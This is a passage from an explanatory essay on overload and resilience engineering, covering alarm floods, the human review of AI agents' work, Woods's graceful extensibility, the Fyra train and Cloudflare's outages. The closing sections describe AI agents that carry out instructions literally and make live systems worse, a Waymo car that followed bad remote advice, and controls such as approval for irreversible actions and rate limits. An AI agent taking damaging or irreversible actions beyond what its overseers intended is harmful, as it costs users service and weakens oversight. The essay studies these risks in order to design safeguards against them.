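Operators of industrial plants have faced similar surges for decades, called alarm floods, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. Engineers usually add an alarm because it would be useful on its own, but a single fault can set off hundreds. The sepsis alerts that multiplied in American hospitals in early 2020 also shared a cause.

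One remedy is to group alarms by their probable cause, so that the operator sees "power lost in unit 3" instead of 80 warnings. Waymo's blackout marker similarly replaces many decisions about individual junctions with one human decision about a region. But grouping can hide a second, unrelated fault. A car in a marked blackout might need help at a junction for another reason, such as a fire hose across the road, so it must still be able to request help.

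### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent that carries out long tasks on its own, such as writing software or preparing medical records, may never ask its supervisor a question, but someone usually has to check its work.

Suppose one person reviews the work of 20 agents. Each agent submits something every two hours, and each submission takes five minutes to check. That makes ten checks and 50 minutes of work an hour, so the reviewer is busy but can keep up. Then a shared database changes its format, and half of the submissions contain subtle errors and take 20 minutes each to check. The reviewer now needs 125 minutes for every hour of submissions.

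A reviewer can hide overload by reading faster, whereas a car waiting at a junction makes it visible. At six minutes per submission, the reviewer still approves ten an hour and no backlog forms, but more and more errors get through. This is decompensation, and the queue length is the measure that stays normal. A manager could detect this by occasionally planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewer catches.

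Hurried answers to vehicles carry a similar risk. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Nobody has said that the agent was rushed. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but the case shows that a car will sometimes follow it.

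There is little direct evidence on how much time people spend checking agents. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a research review, found 13 reports on systems that met its definition of agentic AI. Only two evaluated nurses working with such a system in live care. None of the 13 established that the technology reduces nurses' total workload over an episode of care, including oversight. The review presents this as a gap in the evidence, not as a sign that the systems fail.

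In the London simulation, physicians wanted a second opinion in 40 per cent of cases before they saw any AI advice, and in 57 per cent after they saw unsafe advice. Safe advice produced no significant change. This suggests that senior doctors would receive about 17 extra requests for every 100 pieces of unsafe advice. Answering them would be a sensible use of senior doctors' time if unsafe advice were rare and scattered, but those doctors would become a bottleneck if a faulty update gave a whole hospital bad advice on the same morning.

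### Whether better AI will ask for less help

One objection is that these problems are temporary, because better AI will make fewer mistakes and ask fewer questions. Waymo's experience gives this some support. In a letter to Senator Markey, Waymo reported that software improvements have materially reduced the number of requests per mile, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Waymo expects this trend to continue and plans to adjust its staffing accordingly.

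That last step is the dangerous one. Suppose the company with 1,000 vehicles improves its software until each one needs help only every 20 hours on ordinary days. On average, fewer than two operators are busy, and seven on duty would handle random variation as safely as 30 did before. The table shows what happens in a long emergency, depending on whether the software also reduces requests during the emergency and whether the company cuts staff.

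| Software and staffing | Operators on duty | Operators needed in the emergency | Wait for help | Vehicles waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 400 | 62 minutes | 93% |
| Better on ordinary days only, staff cut | 7 | 400 | 4 hours 41 minutes | 98% |
| Ten times better in both, staff cut | 7 | 40 | 3 hours 56 minutes | 83% |
| Ten times better in both, staff kept | 30 | 40 | 17 minutes | 25% |

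Software that improves only on ordinary days makes the emergency worse, because it gives companies a reason to cut the staff who would have dealt with it. Even software that performs ten times better in the emergency does little good if the company cuts its operators to match the ordinary load. The objection is right when engineers can remove the cause of the surge altogether. Waymo may have nearly done this for power cuts, but engineers can do it in advance only for disturbances they have thought of.

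Keeping all 30 operators also has a drawback. Each would answer fewer than two requests an hour, down from about 17. Like the long-haul pilots who rarely flew by hand, they would get less practice, just as the remaining requests became harder. Cutting the staff to seven would give each operator about seven requests an hour but leave fewer operators for surges. A company could avoid this tradeoff by using simulated emergencies for practice. Waymo retrains its agents every six months, but it is unknown whether that is enough. The argument that remote operators lose their skills relies mainly on the comparison with pilots.

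Designers can also make waiting less harmful. Smith writes that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as less automated than one that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe place by itself. If every car in San Francisco had been able to pull over while it waited, the same backlog would have annoyed passengers but not delayed an ambulance.

Records that companies already have could largely settle the dispute about better AI. Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a car, so its logs would show how many requests each car made per minute, and how long each wait lasted, on ordinary days and during power cuts, floods and gridlock. If requests per car in emergencies fall at least as fast as the number of available operators per car, the objection holds. If only the ordinary rate falls, the risk is growing. But all seven companies that Senator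 Markey's office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles.

Loss of practice needs a separate test. A company could give its operators unannounced simulated emergencies and compare those who had recently answered many requests with those who had answered few. It would have to assign caseloads at random, because managers probably send the most requests to the operators they trust most.

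## Graceful extensibility: finding more capacity when limits are reached

Simulated emergencies prepare operators for events that someone has anticipated. For other events, an organisation depends on graceful extensibility, its ability to find more capacity when it reaches its limits. Woods introduced the term because researchers were already using "resilience" to mean several different things.

Suppose an emergency department with room for 20 patients receives 35 after a bus crash. If it had built 35 places in advance, it would be robust to a crash of this size. If the crash overwhelms it but it is back to normal by morning, it has rebounded. If it follows a plan to turn away patients with minor injuries and keep its 20 places for the worst cases, it shows graceful degradation, a planned, gradual loss of less important functions. If staff turn a recovery room into a treatment area, borrow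 surgeons from the operating theatres and treat all 35, it shows graceful extensibility.

The last two overlap. Woods counts new priorities among the things a system can draw on at its limits, so turning away minor injuries is part of extending capacity if it frees nurses for the recovery room. It is debatable whether a hospital that had planned to use the recovery room is extensible or just more robust than it looked. Extensibility is compatible with preparation, since Woods (2019) argues that responding to surprise requires investment beforehand. The useful distinction is between specific and general preparation. A stock of burns dressings helps after a fire, while nurses who have worked in several departments help in almost any emergency.

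Whether a system can find more capacity at its limits also depends on what counts as the system. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) applies graceful extensibility to software services, whose engineers tend to think of the system as the software alone. The software may be unable to handle a new kind of fault, but the software and its engineers together often can.

### Two assumptions and ten statements

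Woods published a full theory of graceful extensibility in 2018 to explain why some systems keep adapting for decades while others adapt at first but collapse when their surroundings change again (Surfing Complexity, *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change*, 2021). He assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops, and derives ten statements from these assumptions. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) summarises the statements in three groups, which concern the risk of saturation, the way neighbouring units (people, teams, machines or organisations) affect one another, and the limits of what any unit can know.

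The core argument is that every unit has limits, that it is uncertain where they lie, and that events will eventually exceed them. No unit has enough capacity to manage this risk alone, so each unit's survival depends on neighbours that will give up some of their own capacity to help.

Woods calls the statements "proto-theorems", and they are not all equally secure.

| Statement | Does it follow from the assumptions? | Evidence that would count against it |
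|---|---|---|
| Every unit's capacity to adapt is limited | Yes, because resources are finite | None that is realistic |
| Events will exceed that capacity | Only if changes are large enough and the unit lasts long enough | Many long-lived units that never reach their limits |
| Units usually misjudge their own capacity | No | Managers who accurately predict their limits before a drill |
| No unit has enough capacity alone | No | Isolated units that survive surprises as often as connected ones |
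| Help from neighbours prevents collapse | No | Equal rates of collapse with and without help |

The second statement is less certain than it seems. A pump with a 1 per cent chance each year of meeting a disturbance it cannot handle has an 82 per cent chance of never meeting one if its owner replaces it after 20 years. The statement is much more likely to hold for a hospital or a power grid, which has to last indefinitely.

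### Why a neighbour would help

A unit that lends capacity increases its own risk. Suppose two fire services each run short of crews on 2 per cent of days. A shortage causes 100 units of harm without help and 20 with it. Lending crews causes the helper an average of 5 units of harm, because a fire may start in its own district while they are away.

Without an agreement to help each other, each service expects 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of harm a day. With one, each expects 0.02 × 20 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.5 units. The agreement is worthwhile even for a service whose neighbour runs short ten times as often, since its expected harm is still only 1.4 units. But on the day of a request, the chief who lends the crews sees only the harm of lending them. Mutual help therefore works best when both sides expect to deal with each other for years, or have signed an agreement that commits them in advance.

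It also works less well when both services are short on the same days. If half of each service's short days overlap with the other's, and neither can help on those days, the expected harm is 1.25 instead of 0.5. A distant partner is less likely to be hit by the same storm, but its crews take longer to arrive.

### Emergency departments that reorganise

Woods cites as evidence a 2008 study by Robert Wears and colleagues of how emergency departments adapt to changing patient numbers, including in mass casualty events. As a department fills, its staff first work within their usual arrangements, then stretch them, and in a disaster they reorganise the work.

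A department has to act early, like a fire commander who may need reinforcements. Suppose the department with 20 places can stretch to 28 by using corridors and chairs, and can fit more only by opening the recovery room, which takes 45 minutes. If patients are arriving ten an hour faster than they leave, the department will gain seven or eight patients while staff prepare the room. Staff therefore have to start when it has about 20 patients, before it begins to stretch.

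Descriptions like these are good evidence that departments can reorganise, but they do not show how often departments try and fail, or whether those that are better at reorganising lose fewer patients.

### The train that ran for 39 days

In the Dutch study, Moerman and colleagues set out to test the theory on the V250, a high-speed train also known as the Fyra. The train entered service between Amsterdam and Brussels on 9 December 2012, after more than eleven years of preparation. On 17 January 2013, the operators withdrew every V250 because the trains kept breaking down and ice had caused one to lose a base plate.

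The Dutch and Belgian railways had little experience of designing high-speed trains. To transfer the risk, they signed a contract that made the manufacturer responsible for everything up to delivery. This made it harder for them to monitor the design and testing, so they learned of problems late. The trains arrived five years behind schedule. When the trains began to break down, the operators set up a helpdesk for drivers and put more staff on the platforms, the kind of extension the theory describes. But the manufacturer did not share everything it knew about defects, and the organisations had not coordinated their fallback plans. The older train service on the route had also ended, so passengers had no ready alternative.

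Moerman and colleagues collected reports, videos and internal memos, many of them connected with a parliamentary inquiry. They marked 430 relevant items, narrowed these to 176, and compared those with 24 patterns taken from Woods's ten statements. They found 21 of the 24 patterns.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because the three patterns not fully observed include some of the theory's most distinctive ideas. Nobody on the project tracked the capacity for manoeuvre or compared it with coming demands, and the evidence did not support a distinction between everyday capacity and the extended capacity a system finds near its limits. Almost any theory of failed projects would predict many of the patterns that did match, such as over-optimistic plans and conflicting interests.

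A match could also mean very different things. One of Woods's statements is that units in a network can share the risk of saturation. On this project the units largely failed to do so, but Moerman and colleagues still counted the statement as a match. It is hard to think of a result they would have counted as a mismatch. They also considered no rival theory, and one researcher did all the coding, which they acknowledge could have introduced confirmation bias.

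### Whether the theory could be wrong

These problems extend beyond trains. Most of the evidence for graceful extensibility comes from cases that researchers chose because they already knew the outcome. They can credit extensibility when an organisation survives a surprise and blame too little of it when one collapses. The theory's central claim is also extremely broad. A lecture abstract from IEEE CSS, a society of control engineers, presents it as a discovery that every adaptive system at every scale must have this ability. No evidence could refute that claim if the theory's supporters can always find hidden extensibility in a system that survived.

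Woods answers the charge of selection bias by pointing to contrasting cases. Some researchers have studied organisations where extensibility grew to make up for brittleness, and others have studied organisations that exhausted or undermined their extensibility and then failed. This is better than collecting only successes, but a researcher who knows how a case ended can still find whichever factor would fit the theory.

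Woods has a stronger case on measurement, at least for machines such as autopilots, whose remaining capacity engineers can calculate. He also cites demonstrations in networks of digital services. But Moerman and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, concede that nobody can yet measure the capacity for manoeuvre in a project like the one they studied.

A fair test would measure extensibility before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could run unannounced drills at 80 emergency departments in the autumn to find out how many extra patients each could take within an hour, and how fast neighbouring hospitals would send help. They would agree in advance what counts as a breakdown, such as leaving a critically ill patient untreated for an hour, and then record which departments broke down over the winter.

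Suppose 20 of the 40 departments with the lowest scores broke down, and only 8 of the 40 with the highest. Luck alone would produce a gap that wide in roughly one such study in a hundred. The researchers would also need to adjust for ordinary differences in beds, staff and patient numbers. If the gap disappeared after that adjustment, the high-scoring departments would have held up because they were bigger or better staffed, which is robustness, and the theory would have failed in a setting that should favour it. Assigning mutual-help agreements at random would be a stricter test of the claim about neighbours.

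### Preparing without a list of events

Much of the practical advice is sensible even if the theory turns out to be wrong. Fire commanders keep a tactical reserve, and hospitals can sign agreements with neighbouring hospitals. An organisation can also rank its functions before an emergency, so that nobody has to argue during one about what to drop.

People will improvise anyway, and improvisation creates problems that appear later. After a large outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for Cloudflare's customers. These included whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, whether anyone had set up new accounts "just for now", and whether there was a plan to close them. A workaround that keeps a company running during an outage may leave its network open to attack afterward.

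Engineers can practise through fault injection, which means deliberately breaking part of a working system, such as a server or a network link, while they are ready to repair it. Suppose a backup breaks unnoticed once every two years on average, and engineers repair it as soon as a test reveals the fault. The backup will be out of order about 21 per cent of the time with yearly tests, and about 2 per cent with monthly tests.

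This by itself makes the system more robust to faults that the engineers have chosen, but Woods values small failures because they exercise skills that also apply to unfamiliar ones. People practise recognising that something is odd, coordinating with other teams, stopping a failure from spreading and deciding which functions to keep. Afterwards they review what happened without assigning blame. Woods acknowledges that the next failure will probably be quite different from the last. It is reasonable to hope that the skills carry over, and researchers could test this by giving practised and unpractised teams a fault that neither has seen.

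Injecting faults can also hurt real users. Breaking one server in a thousand is a modest risk, but cutting power to an intensive care unit would be an unacceptable test, so hospitals have to simulate such faults instead.

Tests of people and machines together should also go beyond normal conditions. The Ohio nurse study did this by including bad predictions. Woods recommends going further by interrupting work that people and software agents are already doing together, to see whether they can coordinate during the disruption. They should then have to resume the work while some effects of the disruption remain. In the same hour, a test for a control room might delay the data by a minute, remove an experienced operator and give the automation a wrong reading.

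### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare is a good case study for these ideas because it failed twice in three weeks, published detailed accounts and then redesigned much of its network. It sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. It handles roughly a fifth of the world's web traffic, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026).

One of Cloudflare's products scores each request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. The scoring model used a list of about 60 features, and the software that loaded the list had room for 200. Matthew Prince, the company's chief executive, explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) that a change to a database's permissions filled the list with duplicates. The list grew past 200 features, the software stopped with an error, and visitors to many websites received error pages.

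The list was using 30 per cent of its limit until one new file took it past 100 per cent, so a gauge of remaining capacity would not have helped.

The failure also confused engineers, who suspected an attack. The database produced a new list every five minutes, and for a while only some of its machines had the changed permissions. Good and bad lists therefore alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate equipment, happened to go down at the same time. The engineers eventually installed an older list, and most traffic was flowing again just over three hours after the trouble began.

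On 5 December, Cloudflare engineers were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released their main change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle it. Following the procedure, they turned the tool off with a kill switch, a safety device whose changes reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule, and that doing so exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic were affected for about 25 minutes.

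Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. In November the new version returned errors, while the old one kept delivering pages but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also turned away real people. In December the old version failed and the new one was unaffected. Running two versions is expensive, but it limited the damage both times because each mistake affected one version more severely than the other.

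### What now fails safely

Cloudflare concluded that both outages spread because settings changes reached its whole network at once, while new software went out in stages. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the redesign. Most settings changes now go out gradually, and a system that monitors the network's health reverses them if something goes wrong.

Rolling out changes gradually can greatly reduce the damage from a bad one. An outage affecting 28 per cent of traffic for 25 minutes does as much damage as a total outage of 7 minutes. If a bad change reached only 2 per cent of traffic and was removed after 10 minutes, the damage would equal that of a 12-second total outage. But gradual rollout also delays useful changes. Both of the changes that caused outages were meant to protect customers from attackers, and if a rollout takes an hour, the last customers wait an hour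 for protection.

Cloudflare also decided what each part should do when it fails. If the network receives a list it cannot read, it keeps using the previous one. If there is no previous one, it delivers the traffic without the bot check. These rules rank delivering websites above scoring their visitors. For some other functions, refusing traffic is safer than letting it through unchecked. The network also has to treat a missing score as "unknown" and not "certainly a bot", as the blocked visitors in November show.

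These measures make the network more robust and let it degrade gracefully. The changes to emergency access add extensibility, because they are useful in almost any emergency, including ones nobody has imagined. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to end it. The company has built backup access to 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff practised using it.

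### The repair that caused an outage

The redesign itself caused an unexpected outage before it was finished. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks where to find them. Staff removed addresses by hand when customers asked, which the company considered risky, so engineers automated it. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the new program was supposed to request only the address blocks awaiting deletion. It left the value of that request empty, so the database returned every block, and the program began deleting them all.

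It removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before engineers stopped it. At that rate, removing the rest would have taken almost two and a half more hours. The slow pace gave people time to notice a fault that the tests had missed. Some customers then restored their own addresses through Cloudflare's website. Engineers had to repair about 300 blocks manually, and the whole incident lasted just over six hours.

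Cloudflare's record with later failures was mixed. In June 2026, a hardware fault in Dallas caused errors for 20 minutes, but Cloudflare moved most of the traffic to other sites. That same weekend, Tech Times reports, engineers were dealing with a certificate problem of a kind they had fixed only days earlier. In November 2026, part of the system that customers use to change their settings went down while stored pages and security features kept working, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). The redesign was meant to keep failures from spreading to more important functions, although the old design might also have contained this one.

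None of this can establish that Cloudflare now handles surprises better. Before November 2025, it had gone more than six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic. If such outages happen once every six years, Cloudflare would have a 91 per cent chance of avoiding one in any seven months, even if the redesign achieved nothing. How quickly engineers diagnose unfamiliar faults would be more informative. In November they spent a long time on the wrong explanation, and gradual rollouts do not teach engineers to diagnose faults.

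### Whether AI agents add capacity at the limits

Cloudflare's redesign includes AI reviewers that check all of the company's code against a book of engineering rules and call for extra human review when code breaks a rule. One rule forbids the programming shortcut behind the November failure. This is a good way to stop an organisation from forgetting what it has learned. But that rule would not have caught the empty request in February, and the book can only cover mistakes that someone has already experienced or foreseen.

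An AI agent that diagnoses and repairs live services could add more capacity to a team whose attention is saturated. It can read thousands of records in the time an engineer takes to open one, and a company can start fifty copies of it in the middle of the night. In November, one copy could have investigated a possible attack while others looked for recent internal changes.

The copies might also all be wrong together. Suppose the engineers fail to find the cause of an incident within an hour 20 per cent of the time, and so does the agent. Let p be this chance of failure and ρ the correlation between their failures. The chance that both fail is

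p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the failures are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both fail 4 per cent of the time. If ρ is 0.5, the figure is 12 per cent. If they always fail on the same incidents, ρ is 1 and the figure is 20 per cent, so the agent adds nothing to the engineers' chance of success. An agent that learns from a company's past incidents and relies on the same monitoring as its engineers is likely to fail on many of the same incidents they do. Fifty copies of one agent fail on nearly all the same incidents as each other, so a different model with a separate source of data might add more capacity than the other 49 copies.

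The agent must also work during the outage. If it logs in through the systems that have failed, or runs on the computers it is meant to repair, it will be unavailable when the engineers most need it. Cloudflare's emergency access for staff would have to cover its agents too.

Woods is more worried about agents that keep working but do the wrong thing. The slides for the 2025 seminar recall the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, which act correctly for the situation they represent internally but cannot detect that the real one is different. February's deletion program was ordinary software, but it failed in this way when it carried out its instructions perfectly on the wrong list. A more capable agent with wider permissions could do more damage before anyone noticed. People would also have to supervise automation that is itself supervising automation,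 and Woods writes in his summary of the eighteen aviation cases that this adds to what crews need to see.

A company therefore cannot decide from an average success rate alone whether to let an agent make repairs. Suppose an agent handles 100 incidents and saves 50 minutes on each of 90, but occasionally makes one worse by a full day. It saves 4,500 minutes in total, and each bad repair adds 1,440 minutes, so it does more harm than good if four of the 100 go wrong. If those four are all unfamiliar faults, the agent increases capacity on ordinary days but reduces it when the system reaches its limits.

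A useful evaluation would separate familiar faults from ones that aren't in any manual, remove one of the agent's data sources partway through, and count harmful repairs separately from failed ones. It would also compare engineers working with the agent to engineers working alone. In the meantime, companies can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a customer's addresses, and let the agent take actions that are usually easy to undo, such as returning to last week's settings. Limiting changes per minute would also help, since engineers saved three-quarters of the address blocks in February largely because the program was slow.
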